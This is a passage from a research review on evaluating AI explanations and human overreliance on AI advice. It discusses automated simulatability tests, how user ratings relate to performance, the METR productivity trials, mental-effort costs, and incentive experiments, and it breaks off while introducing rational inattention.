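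Some studies in the review support this use. People who saw saliency maps were less likely to recommend a biased AI for sale and more likely to recommend a sound one, although they did not reject the biased one completely. Professional developers said in interviews that maps helped them form and test hypotheses about what their systems relied on. But a few examples could also convince them that they had found the problem, and they then stopped looking for others. A prediction test would not reveal this failure if the researcher picked the cases, because deciding which cases to examine is part of a developer's job.

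A high average score can also hide the cases that matter most to a safety evaluator. Someone who correctly predicts 99% of an AI's ordinary answers may still miss a rare and dangerous one. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is an average and may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case.

### Replacing the person with a language model

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 language models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on seven sets of yes-or-no questions. For example, a model might answer whether a patient had heart disease and give an explanation. Five other language models, rather than people, then predicted its answer for a second patient who differed in at most two recorded features, first without the explanation and then with it.

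Across 7,000 such pairs, explanations raised prediction accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 points, depending on which model gave them. This was 11% to 37% of the largest possible gain. A model's own explanation also helped more than an explanation from a different model that had given the same answer, so explanations seem to contain some information specific to the model that gave them. For about 6% to 15% of explanations, all five predictors were wrong.

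Predicting a model's answers from its explanations is a reasonable way to check whether the explanations match its behaviour, a property known as faithfulness, and the test is easy enough to repeat thousands of times. It is weaker evidence that explanations help people, partly because a language model may be able to predict the answers without using the explanations.

In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found signs of this when they had language models predict the outputs of text classifiers. Half of the outputs were wrong, so a language model that always predicted the correct class would score 50%. Given only a task description and the class names, the language models scored above 70% on several datasets. They must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes there, without seeing any of its outputs or explanations.

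Adding explanations changed the scores only slightly. In one test, the classifier had to use biographies to tell dentists, physicians and surgeons apart. One explanation method associated dentists with words such as "dentistry" and "teeth", while another gave words such as "scholarship" and "professor" as evidence that someone was not a dentist. The simulators averaged 71.2% with either method.

Researchers can try to block this shortcut by replacing the class names with labels such as "Class 1". Poché and colleagues then added a sham explanation that revealed which class each label stood for but nothing about how the classifier worked. It outscored every real method. Their simulators were small models that did not reason before answering, so stronger ones may use explanations better. Explanations made more difference on harder tasks, such as distinguishing anger from annoyance.

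Automated predictors can also gain much more from explanations than people do. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. With explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, which may be due to chance, while their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. On the same kind of task, explanations raised accuracy by about 15 points for strong language models and about 31 for weaker ones, though these averages also cover explanations from two other models. A language model's predictions matched people's on only about 60% of the questions they answered, compared with 50% expected from random guessing. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, likewise found that a language model did not accurately simulate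 the behaviour of their 30 human participants.

Seeing a model's reasoning improves automated predictions of its answers partly because the reasoning helps with the question itself. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), a language model predicted other models' answers to questions about a passage of text. Seeing one model's step-by-step reasoning improved predictions of that model's answers by 24.0 points, and predictions of other models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. About three-quarters of the gain therefore remained when the reasoning came from a different model than the one being predicted.

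Forward simulation with people at least measures whether they can understand an explanation when they have to use it. If language models make the predictions instead, the test no longer shows whether people can understand the explanation or how tiring it is to read. Step-by-step reasoning helped the model making the predictions far more than brief justifications written after the answer, which added only 3 to 4 points. A developer relying on such a test might therefore choose the version of the invoice software with long explanations, even if clerks would seldom read them.

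## Whether liking, trusting or finding an AI usable predicts performance

Asking people for their opinion of an AI is easier than having them predict its answers, and it at least involves the people who would read the explanations. These opinions cover four different things, which studies often group together as satisfaction, and none of them is the same as using the system.

| | What it is | How researchers measure it |
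|---|---|---|
| Stated preference | Which version a person says they would rather have | A choice between versions, or a ranking |
| Trust | Willingness to depend on a system that could be wrong | Agreement with statements about trusting it |
| Perceived usability | How easy and useful the system seems | Questionnaires, after each task or at the end |
| Perceived performance | How well or how fast people think they worked | Estimates of their own accuracy or time |
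| Use | Whether people open the system and keep it | Logs, screen recordings, subscriptions |

The invoice clerk could judge the AI differently on each measure. She might prefer the version with a full page of reasons, distrust what it says about new suppliers, find it slow to read, believe it saves her half an hour a day, and still not open it on busy mornings.

### Liking and performance in ordinary software

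Long before anyone tested AI explanations, usability researchers disagreed about whether people perform better with the systems they like. Nielsen and Levy's *Measuring Usability* (1994) compared how much people liked a system with how well they performed with it across 57 published studies. In about three-quarters of cases, people preferred the interface they performed better with. In a 2001 article, Nielsen put the correlation between preference and performance at 0.44 (1 is a perfect positive linear relation and 0 is none), based on 113 pairs of interfaces designed for the same task. By contrast, Frøkjær, Hertzum and Hornbæk (2000) analysed one experiment and a selection of conference papers, found no correlation between accuracy, speed and satisfaction, and advised researchers to measure all three.

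Nielsen and Levy had to work from published summaries. For *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures*, Hornbæk and Law (2007) asked the researchers behind 386 studies for raw data and got usable data from 73.

| Measures compared | Studies | Average correlation (95% interval) | Studies with a positive correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and speed | 54 | .247 ± .059 | 87% |
| Speed and satisfaction | 45 | .196 ± .064 | 81% |
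| Accuracy and satisfaction | 39 | .164 ± .062 | 86% |

The link between satisfaction and accuracy is therefore weak but real. If both measures follow roughly bell-shaped distributions, a correlation of .164 means that the more satisfied of two randomly chosen people is also the more accurate about 55% of the time. Stated preference predicted performance slightly better. In the studies that also recorded errors or time, error rates were about 13% with the preferred interfaces and 18% with the others, and people worked about 20% faster with the ones they preferred.

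Part of the gap between Hornbæk and Law's .164 and Nielsen and Levy's 0.44 may come from what each analysis compared. Hornbæk and Law correlated the scores of individual people, some of whom give everything high marks. Nielsen and Levy compared interfaces, and averaging over many users removes much of that noise. A developer choosing between two designs is also comparing interfaces, so .164 probably understates how useful ratings are to her. If she went by ratings alone, though, she would still pick the worse interface in about one case in four.

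When users give ratings also matters. Sauro and Lewis (2009), in *Correlations Among Prototypical Usability Metrics*, analysed 90 usability tests and found correlations of .44 to .60 between common measures when people rated each task as they went, but only .16 to .24 when they gave a single rating for the whole test. In *Do Users Fail A Task And Still Rate It As Easy?*, Sauro reports that 14% of users who failed a task gave it the highest possible rating, even though they rated it promptly.

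Hornbæk and Law sorted the studies into three levels of task complexity, from clicking on objects to drafting privacy policies, and found no sign that the link weakened as tasks got harder. The link between accuracy and speed did depend on the kind of error. Mistakes along the way, such as a wrong click, correlated at .441 with speed, while mistakes in the finished result correlated at only .155. A bad decision is a mistake in the finished result. Someone who clicks on the wrong menu loses time and notices at once, but a clerk who pays a fraudulent invoice may not find out for months, so her mistake is unlikely to affect how she rates the software that morning.

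Hornbæk and Law's data do not justify their further conclusion that people's perceptions of their own performance are generally unrelated to their actual performance. The average correlation was .22 between perceived and actual accuracy and .30 between perceived and actual speed, both higher than the .164 in the table. Neither differed significantly from zero, but the accuracy figure came from only six studies and the speed figure from five, and the results varied widely.

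### Ratings of language models

Two recent studies of language models detected no link between people's opinions and the results. *GAUGE* (2026) examined AI agents that carry out tasks for customers. Panel members read 150 conversations and rated their own satisfaction, the agent's tone, clarity and helpfulness, and whether they would return. No rating was reliably associated with whether the agent had completed the task. The five ratings correlated so closely (.61 to .97) that they amount to one general impression of a pleasant conversation. However, the raters were onlookers with no stake in the outcome. A sample of 150 would also miss a true correlation of .164 about half the time, so the result is compatible with the weak correlation found in older software.

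What people hear about a model beforehand also affects how they rate it. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, gave each of 162 people one of six language models, with a description that was accurate, too flattering or too modest. For example, some people using GPT-3.5 read that it was GPT-5. Participants worked with their model to recreate an image, write a message to an employer and invent funny acronyms, and GPT-5 scored the results.

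Before starting, people given a flattering description of the model rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 for those given a modest one. The gap narrowed with use but did not close. The quality of their work depended on which model they actually used, not on the description. How far people changed their opinion of the model had no detectable relation to the quality of their work. It was closely related to whether they felt the model had met their expectations and to how much confidence they had gained.

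Two features of the design weaken this finding. Someone who expects good work and gets it has no reason to change a rating, so changes in opinion are an imperfect test of whether opinions match performance. The same people also reported their expectations, confidence and impressions in one sitting, so a good mood could have raised all three. The evidence for an effect of the description is stronger, because Morabito and colleagues assigned the descriptions at random. When a developer compares ratings of two decision aids, any difference may therefore partly reflect their reputations.

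### Believed and measured speed

METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, has compared perceived performance with measured performance in ordinary work. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly chose the tasks on which the programmers could use AI if they wanted to.

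The programmers took 19% longer on tasks when AI was available. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20%.

The slowdown is somewhat uncertain. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reanalyzes the data with a method suited to small samples and gives a 95% interval from −0.2% to 41.6%, which just includes no effect. METR's own interval runs from about 2% to 39%. But the programmers believed AI had saved them 20% of their time, which is far outside both intervals, so the evidence that they misjudged AI's effect is stronger than the evidence that AI slowed them down.

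The developers' forecasts of how long each task would take had a correlation of about .6 with the actual times, both with and without AI. They could rank their tasks by length but misjudged how much difference AI made, perhaps because nobody does the same task both with AI and without it. Screen recordings showed that when using AI, they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's output or doing nothing visible. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made it feel faster.

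Programmers' belief in AI predicted whether they would use it better than it predicted how fast they would work. In the recordings that Becker and colleagues labelled, programmers used AI on about 84% of the tasks where it was allowed. Because AI was optional, programmers who cared only about speed and judged their speed correctly would have stopped using AI wherever it slowed them down. The researchers suggest that overoptimism kept the programmers using it.

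The trial measured time and not the quality of decisions, and it tested early-2025 tools on programmers who knew their code unusually well. In METR's February 2026 follow-up, which began in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original programmers took 18% less time with AI (95% interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 newly recruited programmers took 4% less time (15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true saving was probably larger. Some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

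Workers have meanwhile begun to report much larger gains from AI. In METR's May 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents gave lower estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work, with medians of 1.4 to 2 times depending on the wording of the question. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR looked closely at seven people who reported at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could inspect the published work of two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating. AI may well speed up most of these workers by now, but their estimates are poor evidence of how much.

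### Preferring an AI and choosing to use it

People can also be wrong about what makes them want help. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) asked 50 people which of two imaginary emails they would rather have an AI help them draft. The 16 emails varied in urgency, effort, the importance of the sender and whether the request was routine. Over 750 choices, only effort had a significant effect. Its correlation with how strongly people favoured an email was .597, while the correlation for urgency was about zero. Yet when participants ranked the four factors afterwards, they put urgency first.

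The paper calls this a complete inversion, but the rankings were nearly tied, with an average position of 2.06 for urgency and 2.18 for effort. People also seemed keener on help with urgent emails when these were routine, so urgency may have had opposite effects in different cases, though this difference was not statistically significant. A rule based on the rankings predicted 57.7% of the 750 choices and a rule based on people's behaviour predicted 61.3%, a difference of only about 27 choices. Weighting all four factors equally did slightly better than the rankings, at 58.9%.

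People mentioned urgency in 20% of the reasons they gave when choosing, but in 66% of their reflections at the end. Like the usability ratings, their explanations were closer to their behaviour when researchers asked straight away. Nobody wrote an email in the study, so it cannot show whether people want help where it would improve their work.

In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether people would use the AI they liked best. They measured the values of 121 people and showed each person three AI advisors' replies to eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a friend's birthday party or prepare for a work presentation. One advisor recommended the option that the person's values favoured and gave reasons based on those values. The second recommended the same option for other reasons. The third appealed to the person's values but recommended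 the opposite option. For example, it might tell someone who cares more about friends than achievement to skip the party because wearing herself out would not help the friendship.

Asked which advisor they would consult about a similar dilemma, people chose the third 40% of the time, the first 31% and the second 29%. When they then chose an advisor for new tasks, without seeing how the advisors would handle them, the third went from 8 points ahead of the first to 6 points behind. The shift was statistically significant, although the new 6-point gap could be due to chance. People were also less willing to use any advisor when its role was larger. They turned down all three in 12% of cases when the advisor would only be consulted, 27% when it would draft a message for them to check, and 38% when it would act for them.

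The 12% and 38% figures can be compared fairly directly because both come from the same six tasks. The change in the favourite is harder to interpret because people had replies in front of them and had to pick an advisor in the first part, but relied on memory and could refuse in the second. All the choices were hypothetical and the dilemmas had no right answers, so the study measured neither real use nor performance. It does show that the AI people prefer in a side-by-side comparison may not be the one they would pick for a job.

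### Ratings as a guide to use

A defender of ratings can accept all this and reply that they were never supposed to measure the quality of decisions. Where people can ignore an AI, a good one that nobody opens is worthless, and ratings may predict whether people will open it. Let *u* be the share of cases in which people use the AI, and suppose that these cases are no harder or easier than the rest. Then

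overall accuracy = accuracy without the AI + *u* × (accuracy with the AI − accuracy without it).

Clerks made fewer correct decisions with the long version of the invoice software than with the other because they seldom read it. If they had also rated it poorly, the developer would have seen from their ratings that it was the worse choice.

The same formula shows the danger of relying on ratings alone. Suppose the clerk gets 16 of 24 invoices right on her own, but only 14 with a third version that is pleasant and misleading. If she opened it on 9 mornings in 10, her average would fall to 14.2. Liking it more would do more harm, because she would use it more often. Something similar seems to have happened in METR's first trial, where the loss was in time rather than accuracy. A rating can help estimate *u*, but only a decision task can show whether the term in brackets is positive.

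Trust works in a similar way once the advice is on the screen. The doctors in Srinivasan and Thomason's study followed more of an AI's advice when they trusted it more, whether the advice was right or wrong. More trust therefore improves decisions if the AI is right often enough when the two disagree, and makes them worse if it is not. The correlation between trust and performance will differ between these two kinds of system.

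The evidence that ratings predict use is mostly indirect. Morabito and colleagues cite earlier research in which people's expectations influenced whether they adopted or abandoned a technology, and the programmers who avoided METR's follow-up were acting on their opinion of AI. But people who are short of time also rely on systems they have a low opinion of, and when software shows its advice by default, users may not have to decide whether to open it, which leaves no such decision for a rating to predict. Asking people what they would pay to keep AI tools is not much more reliable. The median respondent to METR's survey said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep the tools for a month, but some named more than their whole estimated pay. METR suggests that a better test would be to repeat the question and then actually take away some people's access for a month.

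## Mental effort as a reason for looking less closely

The argument from optional attention assumes that people often save effort, but they may also accept advice unchecked for other reasons. An accounts clerk who pays a bad invoice may have decided that checking wasn't worth the trouble, or she may never have thought of it. A bonus for catching mistakes would probably influence her in the first case but might have little effect in the second.

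### Two explanations of uncritical acceptance

One explanation is that overreliance is a bias built into human thinking. It comes from dual-process theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman pioneered. The theory distinguishes fast, automatic thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). People think fast by default, and slow thinking corrects their fast judgements only when something triggers it. When the clerk sees "pay" on her screen, the word becomes the starting point for her own judgement, and the reasons beneath it make the software look competent even if she hardly reads them.

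Vasconcelos and colleagues argue instead that people choose a strategy. The clerk can judge the invoice alone, check the software's recommendation or copy it. She picks the option with the best balance of benefit against time and effort, though not necessarily consciously. They point out that people rarely use an automatically suggested reply for an important email to their boss, which would be odd if they inevitably accepted suggestions uncritically.

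The two explanations differ most clearly on what would reduce overreliance. If slow thinking rarely starts, larger rewards and easier explanations should help only a little, and the interface may have to interrupt people. If people weigh effort against benefit, overreliance should fall without any interruption when a right answer is worth more or checking gets easier. These predictions overlap somewhat, because high stakes may trigger slow thinking and fast thinking can notice a glaring mistake. The idea that overreliance is a chosen strategy is also hard to refute, because whenever a larger reward fails to change behaviour, its defenders can say that checking must have taken more effort than it seemed to. Evidence from outside AI research on how strongly people avoid mental effort is therefore useful.

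### What people give up to avoid mental effort

The simplest test is to count how often people choose an easier version of a task over a harder one. In *The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance*, about 810 people made quick judgements about numbers, and the easier version required them to switch between two rules only 10% of the time. They chose the easier version in 65% of cases. They were almost as accurate on the harder version (93% against 95%), so fear of mistakes is unlikely to be the main reason they avoided it. People with higher IQs avoided the harder version slightly more, which also suggests that avoidance isn't just a sign of low ability.

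Effort discounting measures this avoidance in money. *What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?* (Westbrook, Kester and Braver, 2013) introduced the method with a memory task in which people see letters one at a time and say whether each matches the one *N* places earlier.

1. The person practises the task at several levels of difficulty.
2. The person chooses between repeating the easiest level (*N* = 1) for $1 and repeating a harder level for $2.
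3. If the person picks the harder level, the offer for the easiest level goes up. Otherwise it goes down. Each adjustment is half the size of the one before.
4. After six choices, the offer for the easiest level is close to the amount that makes the two options equally attractive.

The cost of the extra effort is then

cost = reward for the harder level − equally attractive reward for the easiest level.

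In a study by Westbrook and colleagues, adults aged 18 to 30 found $0.98 for the easiest level of a letter-matching task as attractive as $2 for a level that required matching letters four places back. They would therefore give up $1.02 to avoid the harder level, while adults aged 63 to 88 would give up $1.60. Participants then had to repeat the task at a level they had chosen, so their choices had real consequences. Payment depended on keeping up the effort rather than on the score, and harder levels remained less attractive after the researchers accounted for accuracy and speed.

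People ranged from those who always took the easiest level to those who always took the harder one. Those who gave up less money to avoid effort tended to score higher on need for cognition, a stable tendency to seek out and enjoy effortful thinking. However, this relationship accounted for only about 10% of the variation among the 50 participants.

Other researchers have found effort discounting in different tasks. *Domain-general cognitive motivation* reports it for memory and for understanding speech over noise. In a small experiment in *The role of cognitive effort in subjective reward devaluation and risky decision-making*, people were less willing to take an offer the more times it required them to shift their attention from place to place. Checking an AI's advice is fairly similar, since the clerk has to look back and forth between the reasons and the invoice.

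Effort isn't always unpleasant, though. David, Vassena and Bijleveld (2024) combined 170 studies and found that tasks requiring more mental effort were also much more frustrating. Grund, Roelle and Schmid replied in *Is thinking inherently unpleasant?* (2026) that concluding effort is inherently unpleasant was premature. *Dissociations between data-driven and goal-driven effort reports* supports their caution, since it reports that effort a task demanded was associated with negative feelings, while effort people chose to give was associated with positive ones. Scrutiny of an AI's advice is often voluntary, so a clerk who enjoys catching fraud may find it less of a burden than the memory task suggests.

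The clerk also has less information than people in an effort-discounting experiment. As *Is it cognitive effort you measure?* points out, the method makes the difficulty and the payment explicit, and people have tried each level before they choose. The clerk has to guess how long a page of reasons will take to check and whether it contains a mistake, so she could decide badly even if she weighs the effort against the benefit sensibly.

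### When checking is worth the effort

If the only options are to check the AI's advice or copy it, the idea that people weigh effort against benefit can be written as a rule. A person should check if

(accuracy when checking − accuracy when copying) × reward > cost of checking.

Suppose, using invented figures, that someone is right 95% of the time when they check an AI's answers and 80% of the time when they copy them. Checking then adds 0.15 correct answers per case, which is worth 0.15 cents if a correct answer earns 1 cent and 7.5 cents if it earns 50 cents. Someone who values their time at $12 an hour, or a third of a cent per second, should spend less than half a second checking for the smaller reward and up to about 22 seconds for the larger one. Few checks take less than half a second, so this person would sensibly copy the AI when a correct answer earns only 1 cent.

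Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, give a version that includes a penalty for wrong answers and treats solving the problem alone as the alternative to accepting advice. People accept the advice if

*P*(AI) ≥ *P*(human) − effort cost / (reward + penalty),

where *P*(AI) and *P*(human) are the chances that the AI and the unaided person are right. Someone who would be right 85% of the time alone may therefore accept advice that is right only 80% of the time, if the effort costs more than 5% of what is at stake. No bias or misplaced trust is needed.

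In practice, people act on their beliefs about the accuracies. If the clerk wrongly thinks that copying the software is as accurate as checking it, she won't check it, however large the reward. A larger reward may also fail to improve decisions when checking doesn't make her more accurate, because the term in brackets is then zero. She might not realise this, and might work harder anyway.

Some people describe their behaviour in similar terms. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a quarter of participants said they checked a language model's output depending on the consequences a mistake would have for them, and 11% said they didn't check at all. One participant also reported checking more when the answer seemed illogical. These are self-reports, and the email study by Lai and colleagues found that people can misjudge what drives their choices.

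### Five experiments with mazes

In five maze experiments with 731 crowd workers, Vasconcelos and colleagues tested whether overreliance depends on effort and reward. The simulated AI suggested the correct exit 80% of the time, close to the accuracy of people working alone in pilot tests. Some participants saw only this suggestion, while others also saw an explanation, usually the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its route passed through a wall, so anyone who traced the route could find the mistake.

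| Experiment | New participants | What changed | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | Size of the maze, with or without highlighted routes | Explanations reduced overreliance in hard mazes, but not notably in easy or medium ones |
| 2 | 170 | Written directions such as "left, up, right" in place of highlights | Overreliance was higher with written directions in medium and hard mazes |
| 3 | 31 | Highlights that made mistakes more obvious | Overreliance fell, reaching zero with the most obvious version |
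| 4 | 114 | A bonus of $0.01 or $0.50 per correct answer in hard mazes | Overreliance was lower with the larger bonus |
| 5 | 76 | Pay given up in exchange for explanations | People gave up more in medium mazes than in easy ones, and more for highlights than for written directions |

The easy mazes measured 10 by 10 squares, the medium ones 25 by 25 and the hard ones 50 by 50. When people saw only the AI's suggestion, overreliance was much higher in medium mazes than in easy ones, which is consistent with people copying more when the work is harder. Vasconcelos and colleagues expected highlighted routes to make no difference in easy mazes, where people could quickly find the exit themselves, and to reduce overreliance in medium and hard mazes. They found the expected reduction in hard mazes but not in medium ones.

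The paper appears to report its differences as log-odds, which can be converted into odds ratios. The odds here are the chance of accepting a wrong suggestion divided by the chance of rejecting it. In hard mazes, the odds were about 5.7 times as high without highlighted routes as with them, as they would be if people accepted 50% of wrong suggestions without highlights and 15% with them. In medium mazes the ratio was about 2.5, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 8, so explanations may have helped there, but the estimate is too uncertain to confirm it. The interval for easy mazes was even wider, from 0.2 to 8.8, so the finding that explanations made no difference there is also weak, although Vasconcelos and colleagues count it as a confirmed prediction.

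The researchers also expected the effect of explanations in hard mazes to depend on people's need for cognition, but could not confirm this. They did find such a relationship in medium mazes, but that analysis was exploratory, so the relationship is better treated as an idea for another experiment than as a result.

The comparison between written directions and highlights is the most useful for judging proxy tasks. Both showed the AI's full route, but directions took more work to follow, and people who had them had about five times the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion. A test that made everyone follow the whole route might have shown little difference between the two. The result supports the premise that people can pay less attention to some designs than others because of the effort they demand. However, the group with written directions took part after the others, so the two groups may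 have differed in other ways. Some people may also have followed the directions and lost their place.

People overrelied on the AI about as much with written directions as with no explanation. This slightly favours the idea that people choose a strategy, because the directions should have increased overreliance if merely being given reasons made people trust the AI more.

In the third experiment, the highlight turned blue after the AI's route passed through a wall. No one who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion, but the group had only 15 people. If each saw three wrong suggestions, as the procedure implies, there were 45 chances to overrely, and a true rate of 6% or 7% could still produce no errors. The result also does little to show which explanation is right, because fast thinking is enough to notice a blue line. Outside an experiment, software that could detect where to turn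 the line blue could usually correct its own answer.

The bonuses are a better test because they changed the reward without changing the maze or the explanation. Each person did half the mazes for a possible bonus of $0.01 per maze and the other half for $0.50 per maze. The odds of accepting a wrong suggestion were about 2.5 times as high with the smaller bonus. In the same experiment, the odds were about 12 times as high without highlighted routes as with them. Making the suggestions easier to check thus seems to have helped more than increasing the reward fiftyfold.

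The last experiment adapted effort discounting to explanations. People chose between solving a maze with the AI's suggestion alone for 100 credits and solving it with an explanation for fewer. They gave up 17 more credits for highlights in medium mazes than in easy ones, and in medium mazes they gave up 19 more for highlights than for written directions. With 100 credits worth 10 cents in medium mazes, the latter difference comes to about 2 cents. (The exact amounts are doubtful. According to the formula printed in the paper, choosing the explanation twice in a row would first lower the offer from 50 credits to 25 and then raise it to 37.5, when it should have kept falling.)

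People valued highlights more in medium mazes than in easy ones, although the first experiment could not confirm that highlights reduced overreliance in either. They may have been paying to save time. The amount people will pay for an explanation can accurately reflect the effort they expect it to save without reliably indicating how many mistakes it prevents.

Before turning to mazes, Vasconcelos and colleagues preregistered two studies in which people answered questions about Wikipedia passages, but they stopped both early because the effects did not look large. The harder version had five paragraphs instead of one, but many participants said they had skimmed for the answer, so the researchers reasonably concluded that the longer text had not made the task much more demanding. Still, looking up facts in a document is closer to most office work than solving a maze, and the effects they sought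 did not readily appear there.

### Larger rewards in other tasks

Holstein and colleagues tried paying people to think for themselves. They gave 180 people five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images with an AI's suggestions. One group earned 6 pence for each correct answer, however they reached it. A second earned 3 pence, plus a bonus of 3 pence if they solved the image themselves. A third earned 3 pence, plus a bonus of 6 pence if they solved the image themselves, only when the AI's confidence was low.

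| | No bonus | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's suggestion without trying | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Correct answers | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Chose to solve the image, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |

As the rule predicts, paying for effort clearly made people less likely to accept suggestions straight away, but its effect on accuracy is much less certain. The paper reports both changes in accuracy as highly significant, but each is only about a tenth of a standard deviation, and differences that small easily arise by chance between groups of 60. Some people who chose to solve an image and then gave the AI's answer must have agreed with it, but others admitted they did it for the bonus. An employer who paid the clerk for every invoice she reviewed herself might get a similar result.

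Johnson's *Raising the Stakes* (2025) found evidence against the idea that higher stakes reduce overreliance. In the study, 52 people diagnosed an invented bone disease in computer-generated creatures, with advice from an AI that was right about 28 of 40 cases. One group was told the disease was mild and could earn a £1.50 bonus for their diagnoses, while the other was told it was life-threatening and could earn £4.50. The higher-stakes group took longer over each decision when they had the AI's advice, but accepted more of its mistakes.

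The study was small, and its bonus rules may have weakened the incentive. The £4.50 bonus fell to nothing at 75% accuracy, so someone who didn't expect to do better than that had no financial reason to try. People still spent more time on the task, so a lack of effort can't easily explain their mistakes. Johnson suggests that the task left people unsure of their own judgement, and that they deferred to the AI under pressure.

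In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) found a similar gap between effort and performance without any AI involved. They gave 1,236 students in Nairobi problems that people tend to get wrong, such as estimating the chance that a woman has cancer after a positive scan. Some could earn up to $1.30 and others up to $130, more than a typical month's income for these students. The larger reward increased response times by about 40%, but error rates were statistically indistinguishable between the two groups in five of the six tasks. The exception was the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have an intuitive but wrong answer that people can often correct by thinking again.

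People can miss an AI's mistakes because they don't try hard enough or because they can't recognize them. A bonus helped in the mazes, where almost anyone who carefully traces the AI's route will notice it crossing a wall. In Johnson's task, people who studied a picture for longer might still not have been able to tell whether the AI was wrong. So even if the idea that people choose a strategy correctly predicts how hard they work, it may not predict how well they decide.

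Smaller rewards have had mixed effects. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a bonus for accuracy did not significantly improve people's ratings of factual claims or reduce their overreliance on an AI assistant. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), gaining or losing 10 cents per answer made people request an AI's mostly wrong advice less often and answer more accurately, but they still did worse than people without the AI.

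### Easier checking in other tasks

A highlighted route through a maze is easy to check, but Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that most AI explanations don't help people verify an answer. A list of the words or image regions that influenced an AI may accurately describe how it reached its answer without showing whether the answer is right. Making such a list quicker to read would reduce the effort but might not help people find mistakes.

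In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested this distinction in a task close to office work. They asked 162 people to judge 15 answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three science articles. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another could open three relevant passages, and a third could open an explanation from a language model told to justify the answer.

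| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Correct judgements | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Implied overreliance | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Implied underreliance | 9% | 16% | 2% |
| Usefulness rating (1–5) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 4.5 |

The two implied rows follow from the accuracy and acceptance figures, assuming exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. Both shorter forms of support saved time. The passages probably didn't increase overreliance, but they made people reject more correct answers. The AI explanations more than doubled overreliance compared with the full article, and people rated them the most useful. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

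According to the checking rule, a shorter text takes less effort to check, but an argument for the AI's answer may also make the check less accurate. Another explanation, from dual-process theory, is that a fluent justification makes the answer look competent. The experiment can't separate these explanations, partly because people given AI explanations could not open the article. When a justification sounded plausible, they had little else to judge the answer by, however much effort they were willing to make.

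Evidence and argument also had different effects in a large preregistered experiment described in a review, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026). A language model's explanations made people rely more on its answers, right or wrong, while links to sources, and inconsistencies within wrong explanations, went with less overreliance. But ways to check don't always prevent overreliance. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool while searching for information with a chatbot, and some still overrelied on it. Some of them tried to check an answer by asking the same chatbot again.

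Irons and colleagues also made looking at the evidence less optional than it would be at work. They discarded a participant's responses to an article if the participant never opened it or, in the other two groups, opened the passages or explanations for fewer than four of the five answers. They replaced participants who failed this requirement on two or more articles. The experiment therefore measures how well each kind of support works for people who open it, and leaves out many of those who would have ignored it.

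## When saving attention is rational but the decision gets worse

Under the checking rule, the clerk either checks an invoice, which takes a fixed amount of effort, or copies the software. In practice she can glance at the amount, look up the supplier or phone the warehouse, and stop whenever she likes. Economists model this kind of choice with rational inattention, a theory that Christopher Sims introduced in 2003. In this theory, gathering information takes more effort the more it reduces a person's uncertainty, and she stops when learning more isn't worth the effort. The theory helps to answer whether accurate advice can make a sensible person's decisions worse.

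### Gross and net value

The standard measure of uncertainty is Shannon entropy. If µ(*x*) is the probability that a person gives to each possible state of the world *x*, then

*H*(µ) = −Σ µ(*x*) log µ(*x*).

Entropy is zero when she is certain. For a yes-or-no question, it is highest, at 0.69, when she thinks both answers are equally likely, and it falls to 0.37 when she is 88% sure of one answer. If removing each unit of entropy takes λ units of effort, going from 50% to 88% takes about 0.33λ.

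The gross value of a decision is its expected payoff. Net value subtracts the cost of the information:

net value = gross value − cost of information.

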